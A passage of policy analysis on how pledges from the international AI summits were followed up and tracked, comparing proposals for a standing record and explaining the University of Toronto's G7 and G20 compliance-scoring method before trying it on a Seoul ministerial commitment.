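The other Paris undertakings are harder to use. Governments did act on the UN scientific panel, which they had reaffirmed. The promise to "keep addressing" information integrity is so vague that nobody could show it had been broken. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported the start of the Public Interest AI platform, and a related initiative had $400 million behind it. Neither the launch nor the money shows what the founders did afterwards, so the platform is not in the table below.

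| Textual follow-up | Practical follow-up | No delivery found |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration reaffirms or cites the pledge | Paris: UN scientific panel, International AI Safety Report, institute network, safety frameworks | Paris: severe-risk thresholds |
| Declaration omits the pledge | New Delhi: International AI Safety Report, institute network, safety frameworks | New Delhi: severe-risk thresholds |

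The UN panel is not in the lower row because it had already been set up by the time of the New Delhi summit. Every other entry moves down a row between 2025 and 2026 but stays in the same column. Someone who followed only the declarations would have seen five quiet successes in Paris, and would have been wrong about the thresholds. In New Delhi they would have seen four failures, of which only the thresholds were a real one.

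### What uncited work loses

If the work goes on anyway, its omission from the declaration may seem unimportant, and may even help. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted a separate process for safety, also argued that Washington would accept a narrower focus more easily. The network fits that advice. It kept the United States as a member through a change of administration, a change of name and a summit at which American officials were hostile to anything resembling global rules. A paragraph about it in the New Delhi Declaration might have started an argument the institutes were better off avoiding.

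When the texts stop mentioning the work, governments lose the occasion on which they have to answer for it. Eighteen of the 27 countries whose ministers planned in Seoul to share testing methods have no institute of their own in the network, and the EU represents only four of those. The members could drop "safety" from the name, leave uplift and propensity tests for later and keep the membership at ten without the other countries having an occasion to ask why. The New Delhi text does not mention the network, so delegates in Geneva in 2027 will find nothing in it to ask about. Switzerland, the host, nominated a member of the scientific report's panel but does not belong to the network either.

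Work that the declarations no longer mention also comes to depend on whoever funds it. Britain voluntarily provides much of the report's secretariat and coordinates the network, and no current declaration commits another government to take over if Britain stops funding this work.

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from others until American authorities judged them secure. This conflicted with the British institute's practice of testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration reversed course in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* attributes the return of access to lobbying by Narayan and conversations between ministers and technology executives.

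Both governments belong to the network, and both had agreed in Seoul that their cooperation might include sharing information about models. Repeating that wording in New Delhi would have given Britain a recent text to point to, and the other eight members a reason to raise a dispute that could affect them too, though the wording would still have been too weak to stop the Americans. Instead, the two governments settled the matter between themselves. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

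## Who kept a record of the pledges between summits

The scientific report, the network of institutes and the safety frameworks left enough public evidence for an outsider to work out what became of the pledges behind them. A stocktaking report is meant to do this for every earlier pledge before the next summit, explaining how far governments or companies have carried out each one. The host is best placed to write it, because it has the files and a reason to contact everybody who signed.

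### The four hosts

Hickok and colleagues' review of all four summits cites no report by the British, Korean, French or Indian government on an earlier summit's pledges. The ITU's page on the first three summits cites none either. A ministry may have written one for its own use, or published one that few people noticed. But the ITU probably would not have relied on The Midas Project's figures for the companies if a host had offered its own.

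Each host had earlier commitments it could report on. Britain and Korea came closest to doing so in Seoul, where they asked some leaders to describe their actions since Bletchley, but the next host did not get a list from those speeches. France could have reported on the companies' frameworks and the ministers' thresholds, and India on the Public Interest AI platform. India did publish the results of the working groups it had set up for New Delhi, according to Hickok and colleagues, but their job was to prepare for that summit.

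Some of what the hosts knew reached researchers instead. Velasco and colleagues' 2025 memo drew on a workshop that included representatives of earlier summits' organisers. One co-author, Henry de Zoete, had led the British government's work on Bletchley as the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*.

### Three outside records

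Three organisations outside the host governments have looked back at the summit series or promised to. The ITU did so in its 2025 governance report, and the Oxford initiative in its two memos. In *Building Momentum*, a blog post from the week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partners in several sectors, promised to track the pledges from all four summits.

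| Record | What it covers | Basis for its judgement | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, 2025 | Companies' Seoul commitments | A campaign group's tracker | Six of 16 companies met them in full, four in part, and six fell short |
| Velasco and colleagues, February 2025 | Main results of Bletchley and Seoul | The authors' own assessment and an expert workshop | Both summits succeeded |
| Velasco and colleagues, July 2026 | The 2025 memo's recommendations | The authors' own assessment | Wider participation, but still no durable structure |
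| Partnership on AI, public from spring 2027 | Pledges of all four summits, as promised in 2026 | Organisations' own reports and an annual assessment | Nothing published yet |

The ITU's only addition to The Midas Project's figures was that company engagement was uneven. Its page also makes the commitments look milder than they were, because it mentions testing, security and published frameworks but not the companies' promise to stop. The page also omits the ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds.

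The first Oxford memo came out on 3 February 2025, according to the landing page by Velasco and colleagues, a week before the Paris summit. By then, the French draft contained its final wording on Bletchley and Seoul. The memo lists four early achievements: the Bletchley Declaration, the companies' commitments, the commissioning of the scientific report and the creation of national safety institutes. Governments and companies had mostly just started or promised these things. The companies' deadline had not yet arrived, so the memo could credit them only with making their commitments. The ministers' threshold pledge is not among the four.

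In the July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues instead assessed how far the summit series had adopted their earlier recommendations. They credited the series with growing in scale and participation and with naming hosts through 2028, but found that it still relied on informal arrangements. They renewed their call for a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda, technical meetings and a separate track for advanced AI. This assessment is a useful check on how governments run the summits, but a government could do well on it by supporting a secretariat, even if it had ignored every pledge it made in Seoul.

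The Partnership on AI has the broadest plan. In its February post, it wrote that people must be able to state what governments agreed at each summit "and exactly where we stand on implementation". On 6 July, Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global AI Progress Hub will collect organisations' accounts of what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, and an annual report will assess them.

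The July announcement is looser than the February promise. It describes a hub that will "begin to track actions emerging from international summits", but does not mention going back over old pledges. A list of actions contains only what somebody did. A hub built that way would have entries for the scientific report and the testing network but none for severe-risk thresholds, since no government has anything to submit. To find unkept pledges, the staff would have to check the declarations against the hub's entries. They may still do so, as the organisation has not withdrawn its February promise.

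They would also have to distinguish the declarations from the companies' separate commitments. The February post says the New Delhi Declaration emphasizes transparency and real-world usage data, but the companies made the promise about usage data. A tracker that repeated this mistake would hold 90 governments to a promise made by about a dozen companies.

### Weaknesses of the records

The hub's most obvious problem is that its data is self-reported. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership on AI's chief executive, said in the July announcement that the field lacks "a verified, shared baseline of what good practice actually looks like", but the announcement does not explain who will verify the entries. The Hamburg Declaration, a 2025 text on using AI for development goals, is outside the summit series but gives an idea of what such records contain. It had a report on its implementation within a year.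 According to BMZ Digital's *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (2026), endorsers reported training more than 256,000 people in AI skills and reaching 270,000 children in a vaccination campaign that used AI. These totals describe useful work, but they don't show which endorsers did nothing or how many people anyone had promised to train.

Partners are helping to fund the Partnership on AI's two projects, but the announcement does not name them. If they include companies that signed the Seoul commitments, the annual report will assess some of its own funders. The organisation already works closely with such companies. Its event at the New Delhi summit had a keynote speaker from Microsoft and a panellist from Google DeepMind, and both Microsoft and Google are Seoul signatories. Publishing a list of funders and the rules for assessing them before the first report would reduce this concern.

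The records also have fewer independent authors than their number suggests. Ten of the 14 people who wrote the 2026 Oxford update had worked on the 2025 memo, so they were largely judging the uptake of their own proposals. The first memo's 30 authors included two people from Google DeepMind. They also included de Zoete, who had worked on Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report that the memo lists among the summits' successes.

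The Oxford group and the ITU are also close. In its 2025 report, the ITU thanks Robert Trager, the memo's senior author, and his team for their help with its conference on AI governance. Sumaya Nur Adan, another co-author of the memo, led the drafting of a white paper for it. The ITU's mention of recommendations to give the summit series a more formal basis may therefore not be a second, independent opinion.

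None of this is improper. The memo lists its authors' affiliations and says that not all of them agree with every recommendation. People who have worked on a summit know things that outsiders do not, but they also have reasons to see it as a success. A reader who counts the ITU and the two Oxford memos as three independent assessments will therefore be too confident.

A more serious gap is that nobody has counted which governments kept the threshold pledge, as the ITU did for the companies' promises. This is partly because checking the plan to collaborate means asking officials in 27 capitals and Brussels what they did. It may also matter that the ITU is an organisation of governments and that the Oxford group relies on their cooperation. As a result, the companies have faced more scrutiny than the ministers, although the summits never officially reviewed the companies.

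The records also go out of date quickly. The ITU's figures describe the companies as of February 2025, so they were a year old by the New Delhi summit and don't reflect that some companies later weakened their promises. More than 17 months passed between the two Oxford memos, and the Paris and New Delhi summits both took place in that time. The Partnership on AI plans an annual report, which would help, but no annual report on this subject has yet reached a second edition.

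### Proposals for a standing record

The most ambitious proposal is a secretariat. In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues compared three sizes:

- **Light coordination.** The host does the work, perhaps with the previous and next hosts in a group of three called a troika. This is cheap and flexible, but records are irregular and knowledge is easily lost.
- **A small core team.** A few staff stay in place for several summits while each host adds its own people. This gives the series some memory but needs continuous funding.
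- **A permanent office.** It has its own staff and money and is independent of the host. It would be the best at tracking commitments, but governments would have to negotiate its funding and location. The OECD already runs similar offices, for instance, but China is not a member.

The memo recommends the small core team over anything more formal, mainly for political reasons. According to the memo, leaders have taken the summits seriously partly because each host could shape the meeting around its own priorities, and governments might lose interest if a permanent office constrained them. For the same reason, the memo leaves hosts with final authority over what their summit produces. A core team could therefore give a host a complete list of unkept pledges, and the host could still leave it out of the declaration.

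The memo's plan would give most decisions to a core group of leading AI countries, provisionally 15 countries and the EU. Thirteen of the 27 countries that made the threshold pledge, including Kenya and Switzerland, are not on the list. If the core group also supervised the record, nearly half of the countries that made the pledge would have no say in how the pledge was judged.

A troika would be easier to set up, but the threshold pledge suggests that it would not be enough. In the spring of 2026 the three governments would have been France, India and Switzerland, which had all made the pledge. A troika helps when a new host does not know about a promise, but not when all three governments would rather discuss something else.

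A report by the host would not require a new body. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations*, a brief written with an Indian research centre, calls on the summits to take stock of past commitments, both for accountability and to avoid repeating old work. But a government that has spent a year persuading 90 others to sign a text is unlikely to open the meeting with a list of those that failed to keep their commitments. It could instead publish what each government submits without grading it. The record would then be self-reported again, but a blank entry would still show that a government had submitted nothing.

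Some people would rather give the review a fixed place on the agenda. Velasco and colleagues proposed meetings of ministers and technical experts between the annual summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments. After Paris, De Zoete wrote "We can't wait 12 months" and called for a summit every six months. The memo also considered having three successive hosts agree on an 18-month agenda, as governments do when they chair the Council of the EU, but warned that the larger countries might dominate and that hosts would find it harder to respond to new developments. The speeches in Seoul showed that an agenda item alone guarantees little.

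The remaining proposal is a public register of commitments. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop in May 2026 with more than 65 participants from five regions. They wanted the register to list each commitment with a named owner and a timeline, and they also wanted reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. They considered borrowing from the traffic-light ratings used with the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records, and from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which covers oil, gas and mining. The group from Asia suggested that every commitment made in Geneva should have an owner and a review process from the start.

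The participants were wary of creating a new bureaucracy, and the Latin American group complained that there were already too many overlapping AI processes. Some therefore suggested connecting the pledges to existing processes, such as the UN dialogue or national AI strategies, but the American government, which rejects global governance of AI, might refuse to report through the UN. Naming who is responsible for each pledge could also make governments more cautious. The Bletchley declaration named no one responsible for its promise to support a research network, which was probably one reason 28 countries could agree to it.

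The register still seems the best of the four proposals. It needs no treaty and very little money. The twelve pledges from Bletchley and Seoul fit in a short table, which one official could keep up to date and send to the next host. Its weakness is that any of the earlier hosts could have done the same, and it is unclear whether one of them will want to.

### What Switzerland has said

Swiss officials have said more about the earlier summits than the Indian government did in its declaration. Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that on 8 July 2026 they said Switzerland was determined to build on the outcomes of Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and that establishing "stable and effective processes" for global discussions would be a priority. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*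 (2026), Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, spoke of advancing the discussions that began at the first three summits.

The phrase "building on outcomes" does not commit anyone to checking them, and the leaders in Seoul, who also said they were building on Bletchley, reported very little about it. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications described its aims more specifically at the May workshop, which it co-hosted. Its officials said they wanted to help establish continuity for the outcomes and work of the series, and were considering how to institutionalise it without duplicating the UN dialogue or the ITU's annual AI conference. Participants from Asia asked whether Geneva would track and carry forward earlier commitments, but the published account of the workshop includes no answer from the Swiss.

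Rösti's views make a large secretariat unlikely. He welcomes international governance of AI if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). A register would fit that description.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises 55 written submissions and a round table of 42 people, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. Many contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. One of the paper's 15 recommendations is to set up a follow-up and tracking mechanism before the Geneva summit, and some respondents wanted a permanent platform in the city. But the mechanism is meant for Geneva's own results, and none of the recommendations is to review the pledges of earlier summits. If the government took the advice literally, its record would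 start in 2027 and leave out the first four summits. The paper reports the views of contributors, who mostly work in Switzerland, and does not commit the government to anything.

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications published a page on 14 August that lists two priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy use, and describes the framework as flexible enough to accommodate new developments. The page does not mention earlier pledges, but it invites governments, companies, researchers and civil society to a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva, any of which could include a review of those pledges. The Swiss government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million francs and has said that sponsors will not influence its agenda or political outcomes. A record of company pledges would need the same safeguard.

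Switzerland would have to report on itself as well, since it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the Paris and New Delhi texts. Outside help may come too late. The Partnership on AI has planned regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, but its hub will not open to the public until spring 2027, and the UN dialogue meets next in New York that May. The Geneva summit begins on 21 June, and if earlier summits are a guide, most of the declaration will be written before then.

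## How G7 and G20 compliance scoring works

Researchers at the University of Toronto have graded G7 and G20 members for years on whether they keep their summit commitments. They select some of the commitments from each summit, check what every member did about them, and give each member a compliance score of −1, 0 or +1 per commitment. Like the AI summits, the G7 and the G20 produce non-binding declarations and have no permanent secretariat, but no outside record of the AI summits includes grades for individual governments.

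### Where the method came from

George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels began this line of work with a study of the G7 summits of 1975 to 1989. According to *G8 Summits and Compliance* (Kokotsis and Daniels, 1999), von Furstenberg and Daniels identified leaders' promises only from each summit's communiqué, ignoring statements and press releases from before or after it. Ella Kokotsis covered the summits of 1988 to 1995 in her own book.

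The G7 Research Group began its yearly reports in 1996, and John Kirton, who directs its G20 counterpart, still adds rules to the manual. The first G20 report covered a single commitment from the 2008 Washington summit, to test whether the G7 method would suit a larger group. The Toronto researchers worked on the G20 reports with a team in Moscow, first at the Higher School of Economics and later at RANEPA, the Russian presidential academy of public administration. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) says the two teams have reported separately since the 2023 New Delhi summit. A summit can therefore have two sets of scores.

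### From commitment to score

A summit produces too many commitments to check them all, so compliance reports score a selection. The latest G7 report, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026), covers 20 of the 148 commitments it counts from that summit; an earlier count was 150. Under the Global Governance Program's coding manual, the selection should cover the summit's main themes and draw on each summit document roughly in proportion to the number of commitments it contains. Selectors apply these criteria first, then consider whether members could comply within a year and whether reliable information exists.

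The director of compliance studies then writes an interpretive guideline for each commitment, with its exact text, a breakdown that separates the goal from the means, background, and the criteria for each score. In Toronto in 2010, for example, G20 leaders agreed to speed up measures to improve the oversight of hedge funds, credit rating agencies and derivatives in an internationally consistent way. A member would receive −1 for taking no new measures, 0 for taking only a few or ignoring international consistency, and +1 for taking new measures and keeping them consistent with other countries' rules.

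For commitments that run for several years, the manual sets a target for each year. If leaders promised in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, members would have to raise $20 billion in the first year. The manual also covers deadlines that have passed. G20 leaders promised in Pittsburgh in 2009 to phase out fossil fuel subsidies in the "medium term". Assessors took this to mean five or six years and accepted slow progress until 2014. When leaders renewed the promise after that, only members that had finished the phase-out or would finish it very soon could receive +1.

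The assessment period runs from one summit to the next, but in practice it closes a few weeks early so that the report can appear just before the new summit. For Kananaskis it ran from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026. Earlier action generally does not count, with two main exceptions. A member that had already done everything the commitment requires, such as ratifying a treaty, receives +1 as long as it does not reverse course. A budget announced shortly before the summit also counts if the government spends most of the money during the period.

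Analysts collect evidence for two to five months. They look first at government press releases and news items, then at international organisations, and finally at major news outlets. They footnote each fact. If they have plenty of evidence, they can stop at about eight actions that clearly show full compliance. If a thorough search finds nothing, the member receives −1 and the analyst lists the places searched.

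The scores are overall judgements, since a single action rarely settles one:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +1 | Full or nearly full compliance |
| 0 | Partial compliance, work in progress, or an obstacle outside the executive's control |
| −1 | No compliance, or action against the commitment |

The EU receives its own score. If most of its G7 member states have not put a relevant directive into national law, the EU receives 0, or +1 if it takes legal action against most of them.

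The groups invite comments on their interim and final reports and change scores when new evidence appears. The G7 interim report covers the period up to the end of the year, when the presidency changes hands. The average score for Kananaskis rose from 75% in the interim report to 80% in the final one, though members also had five more months to act.

### What the percentage means

The researchers average the scores for each commitment, each member and the whole summit, and convert the result to a percentage:

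percentage = (score + 1) / 2 × 100

At Kananaskis, leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Six of the eight members scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average is 6/8 = 0.75, which converts to a percentage as (0.75 + 1) / 2 × 100 = 87.5. The report rounds this to 88%.

The percentage gives half credit for partial compliance, so it is not the share of promises kept. The 80% for Kananaskis summarises 160 scores, of which 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1. Members therefore complied fully in 66% of cases, partly in 28% and not at all in 6%. A member that received 0 for everything would score 50%.

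Journalists and politicians misread compliance scores. Chaturvedi (2024), in *India meets 72% of G20 2023 goals, slips below bloc average*, wrote that India had "achieved 72 per cent of the commitments" from the New Delhi summit, although the researchers check only a selection. At the 2015 Elmau summit, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, spoke of independent institutions that monitor which goals the G7 achieves, and cited the University of Toronto's compliance rate of about 80%. The G7 Research Group's *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) opens with her remarks.

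### Long-run averages

*G7 France: The Évian Summit*, a book for the 2026 summit, gives the G7's average compliance across all subjects and years as 78%. Kirton's *G20@20 Review’s Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (2026) gives the G20's as 71% over 447 assessments.

| Scores | Average | Commitments assessed |
|---|---|---|
| G7, all summits | 78% | not stated |
| G7, Kananaskis 2025 | 80% | 20 of 148 |
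| G20, 2008 to 2024 | 71% | 447 |
| G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 | 70% | 13 of 174 |

Kananaskis had the lowest final score of the last five G7 summits. The others ranged from 90% for Cornwall and Elmau to 96% for Hiroshima. Scores can vary more by subject than by summit. G20 members average 81% on macroeconomic policy and 60% on crime and corruption.

Scores for individual countries depend heavily on which commitments the researchers assessed. The United States came last of the 21 members in the Rio report, with 27%, but received 73% for Kananaskis, level with France. Japan received 88% for Rio but 65% for Kananaskis, the lowest score in the G7. The leaders had made different commitments at the two summits, and the assessment periods overlapped by almost five months, so a sudden change in either government is unlikely to explain the differences.

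### Scores for AI commitments

AI is among the subjects on which G7 governments score highest. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) reports an average of 92% over four assessments and concludes that what the leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". The later scores for the two Kananaskis AI commitments were both 88%, which lowers the average to 91%.

| G7 summit | What members promised | Score |
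|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | Promote programmes that retrain workers for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | Continue to explore ways to advance their work on AI and share research | 100% |
| Cornwall 2021 | Aim to rally partners around a human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | One of six AI commitments | 100% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Sustain investment in AI programmes for smaller firms | 88% |
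| Kananaskis 2025 | Adopt AI for energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

These promises were not hard to keep. A government could meet the Biarritz commitment by holding a few meetings. Leaders at Charlevoix made 24 commitments on AI. By Kirton's count, 21 of them concerned its risks, but the only one scored was about retraining. The four summits from Charlevoix to Hiroshima produced 32 AI commitments, so the 92% figure covers one in eight of them.

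The Hiroshima AI Process has no score as a whole. In 2023 G7 leaders asked their ministers to create it as a forum for discussing generative AI. The 100% score is for a single commitment from that summit and counts action only up to 15 May 2024. The process also produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how those organisations apply the code, as the Italian presidency explains in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). That exercise covers developers, not the governments that the Toronto group scores.

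On digital subjects more broadly, the G7's average falls to 74% over 22 commitments, slightly below its overall average. The G20's is 75% over 19 assessments, slightly above its overall average. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) includes a chapter on the leaders' commitment to work together to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and mitigate its risks.

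### Whether the selected commitments are typical

The Kananaskis report covers 14% of that summit's commitments, and the Rio report covers 7%. The selection is not random, according to the manual. Because the selectors also consider whether members can comply within a year and whether evidence is available, they probably favour commitments that governments can keep and document.

The researchers reply that a disciplined selection can represent the whole. The Kananaskis results allow a partial check. Scott, the G7 Research Group's legal director, counts 70 commitments there on AI, quantum technology and other digital subjects, or 47% of the total. Only six of the 20 assessed commitments, or 30%, were on these subjects. Those six averaged 91% and the other 14 averaged 76%. If digital subjects had made up 47% of the selection, with the same averages, the overall score would have been about 83%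 instead of 80%. This check can't show whether the researchers chose the easier commitments within each subject.

### Easy promises

A government can score well by promising little. The manual compares G7 compliance with Canadian election promises. Four Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had fulfilled an average of 33% of their promises after one year and 72% by the end of their terms. The G7's score of 78% after about a year looks very high by comparison, but parties plan their promises for a full term and the two measures use different methods.

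The researchers have tried to adjust for ambition. In 2000, Juricevic scored each commitment's ambition out of five, partly by whether it changed the status quo. The manual calls this method very time-consuming and now recommends a quicker one, which Kirton added in March 2026. Under it, a commitment has high ambition if members promise to do more than before, and low ambition if they promise to continue, support or reaffirm something. The assessor halves the scores of low-ambition commitments before averaging.

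Halving the scores for low-ambition commitments lowered the average in the interim results for Kananaskis from 75% to 61%. Kirton reports 78% compliance with the 12 high-ambition commitments and "only 35%" with the eight others, and concludes that governments comply better with ambitious promises. But the 35% appears to be the score after halving. If members had averaged 78% and 35% before the adjustment, the overall average would already have been 61%. An average of about 70% for the low-ambition commitments gives the published 75%, so the real gap is about eight percentage points.

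For the 1996 Lyon summit, the manual gives compliance of 78% for 12 high-ambition commitments and 60% for nine low-ambition ones. This difference is in the same direction as Kirton and Rapson's earlier finding on strong verbs, and larger, but it is based on only 21 commitments.

Classifying promises by their verbs also produces odd results. The Kananaskis promise to promote investment in quantum science was a high-ambition commitment because "promote" counts as ambitious, and all eight members received +1 for it. The promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with a set of minimum criteria, was among the most specific of the 20, but "develop a roadmap" counts as unambitious. That promise received the lowest score, 31%.

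### Action that would have happened anyway

The manual requires governments to make a conscious effort, but it does not require proof that the summit caused that effort. A government that fulfils a commitment by chance can still count as having complied. Members could also earn +1 on the promise to sustain investment in AI programmes for smaller firms by continuing programmes they already had.

Analysts give more weight to an action if officials link it to the summit. The manual also warns that leaders often make the same promise elsewhere, for example in a national policy speech, and that only detailed research into how a decision was made could establish its cause. This is a fair reply as long as readers treat the score as a measure of whether governments did what they said, not of how much influence the summit had.

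### Who gathers the evidence

The research groups are networks of scholars, students and professionals, and volunteers produce the entire G7 report. The groups start with government press releases because no third party has filtered them. However, a government that publicizes its work leaves more evidence than one that does the same work with less publicity. According to the manual, information on some members is incomplete, which probably lowers their scores.

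The main protection is that anyone can check the work. The G7 report for Kananaskis has 671 pages and the G20 report for Rio has 1,554, with separate entries for each member. But the groups keep the source of comments anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether a score changed after a comment from a student or from a foreign ministry.

The manual provides for team leaders and editors, but it does not call for two analysts to score the same member independently, so nobody can calculate a kappa for the scores. The published summaries also contain errors, which makes the tables the safer source. The Kananaskis summary reports four perfect scores but names only three, and the introduction to the Rio report mentions nine commitments, but the tables have 13.

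### One score for several situations

A score of 0 can mean that a government launched a programme but has not finished it, did two things out of three, or tried to pass a law that its parliament blocked. Assessors have also given 0 to governments whose constitution stopped them from acting, as with Canada on some details of financial regulation. The lowest score, −1, covers governments that did nothing, governments that did the opposite, and governments on which analysts found no evidence. Wu and Kaur warn that −1 does not necessarily imply an unwillingness to comply.

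Each member's entry explains its score, which answers this objection for people who read the entries, but anyone who sees only the average misses the distinction. Publishing the number of members at each level, which the manual suggests as one way to interpret results, would help.

The manual is also inconsistent about missing evidence. One chapter calls for a score of −1, while the report template leaves members without data out of the average. Suppose six of eight members comply fully, one complies partly and analysts find no evidence on the last. The average score is 81% under the first rule and 93% under the second.

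The manual also gives conflicting rules for calculating a member's fair share of a joint funding promise. One passage bases it on GDP and another on government revenue. With the manual's figures for 2007, France's share of a $20 billion promise by the G8, which then included Russia, would be about $1.4 billion by GDP and $2.7 billion by revenue. A payment between those amounts could earn +1 under the GDP rule but not under the revenue rule.

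These conflicts probably arose because Kirton and his colleagues have added rules piecemeal. The Global Governance Program's 2020 edition lists four additions or updates from that year, including one on action taken before a summit. Comparisons over decades therefore need care. *G7 France: The Évian Summit* puts compliance with G7 trade commitments at 52% for 1975 to 2003 and 78% for 2004 to 2024. The rise may reflect better compliance by governments or a change in how assessors worked.

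### What raises compliance

The Toronto researchers also study why members keep some commitments and not others. They look for "compliance catalysts", features in the text of a commitment or around it that may make governments more likely to act. The manual defines more than 20, including a deadline, a sum of money, a reference to a past summit and a promise to monitor progress. Analysts mark each as present or absent and compare the scores.

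Kirton's 2026 paper summarises what a dozen researchers found for the G20, each studying one subject.

| Feature | Subjects where it went with higher compliance |
|---|---|
| Meetings of the responsible ministers | Climate, environment, infrastructure, labour |
| Strong verbs | Macroeconomic policy, energy, gender |
| Deadlines | Climate, reform of international financial institutions |
| Reference to an international organisation | Climate, gender |
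| Leaders' promise to assess progress later | Macroeconomic policy |
| Self-monitoring | Gender |
| Past G20 commitments | Labour |

The link between ministerial meetings and compliance has the broadest support. Meetings may improve compliance by giving officials a date by which they need something to report, but governments may also hold more meetings on subjects they already care about. The same doubt applies to deadlines, because leaders can more easily accept a date for something they expect to finish.

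There is less evidence that recalling old promises improves compliance. Only the work on labour lists past commitments as a driver, and only the work on macroeconomic policy lists a promise to return to the subject at a later summit. The samples are among the larger ones, with 30 assessments for labour and 40 for macroeconomic policy, but neither finding has support from a second subject.

Some of the other effects look small. Compliance averaged 74% on the six subjects where the G20 works closely with a specialised international organisation, such as the International Labour Organization on employment. That is only three percentage points above the average for all subjects.

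Kirton also argues that compliance rises with the number of commitments on a subject, since macroeconomic policy has the most commitments and the highest score. His tables support this only weakly. The rankings of the 19 subjects by number of commitments and by compliance have a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Development has the second-highest number of commitments but a below-average score of 68%, and terrorism has the second-highest score with only 49 commitments.

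Kirton made these comparisons in response to the G20@20 Review, which South Africa published in December 2025 as host of the G20. The G20@20 Review covered the first full cycle of G20 presidencies. It found that the group had become less effective, partly because of too little continuity between hosts, and recommended another stocktake within three to five years. Kirton wants governments to use the compliance scores in that stocktake.

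## Scoring AI summit commitments by the G7 method

No published study appears to have scored governments on their AI summit commitments the way the Toronto groups score G7 and G20 members. Kirton's table of AI compliance covers only G7 summits, and The Midas Project's grades for the Seoul commitments cover only companies. Partnership on AI has promised to track the pledges from all four summits but has not promised to grade each government.

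The Toronto researchers have, however, scored AI promises made at other meetings, and their method can be tried on the AI summits. This reference's own example below scores five governments on one sentence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement, using one main piece of dated evidence for each. Toronto analysts collect far more evidence, so the resulting percentages illustrate the method and are not a verdict on the five governments.

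### Whether "we recognize our role" is a promise

In the first sentence of paragraph 1.2, ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions". This suits country-by-country scoring because each government can act on it alone, but the verb "recognize" makes it difficult to score as a commitment.

The Global Governance Program's 2020 manual can be read either way on whether "recognize" makes a commitment. Its main list puts "recognize the importance" among phrases that do not, but a passage Kirton added in September 2020 includes "recognize" among the verbs of weakly binding commitments, next to "support" and "reaffirm". The researchers' list of commitments from the G7's 2023 Hiroshima summit also includes "We recognize the need to immediately take stock" of generative AI.

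The Hiroshima sentence at least names an act and calls for it to be done immediately. Paragraph 1.2 names only a role, and a minister can acknowledge a role without saying when, or whether, the government will perform it. If paragraph 1.2 is read literally, every government complied on the day it endorsed the text. Counting it as a commitment would also make it hard to exclude others, since the ministers wrote that they "recognize" something 13 times. It is better not counted as a commitment, which is why it is missing from the list of twelve pledges. The rest of the example nevertheless treats it as one, reading it as "we will establish frameworks".

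### The guideline and the period

*2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar 2025) provides a recent model for a guideline for scoring AI commitments. It covers the G7 leaders' promise to make AI a force for inclusion and equal opportunity in employment. A member earned +1 for at least four strong actions, such as funding research or setting up retraining programmes. One to three strong actions, or several weak ones such as attending meetings, earned 0. Every member received +1 except France, which received 0, so the average was 94%.

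Counting actions suits a promise that many small programmes can help fulfil, but it would work badly for paragraph 1.2, where one good law might be enough. The EU would receive 0 for its entire AI Act, while a government with four modest programmes would receive +1. The guideline here therefore scores a government on what it adopted. It must also specify whether a law counts before it takes effect, because the manual's dictionary leaves its entry for "establish" blank. The table gives a lenient and a strict version.

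| Score | Lenient guideline | Strict guideline |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | The government has adopted a law or official policy on managing the risks of AI that covers frontier models | Legal duties on frontier developers apply by the end of the period |
| 0 | It has promised or drafted one, or its policy covers only part of the task | A legislature has passed such duties, but they do not apply yet or apply in only part of the territory |
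| −1 | It has done neither, or has withdrawn its policy without replacing it | None of the above |

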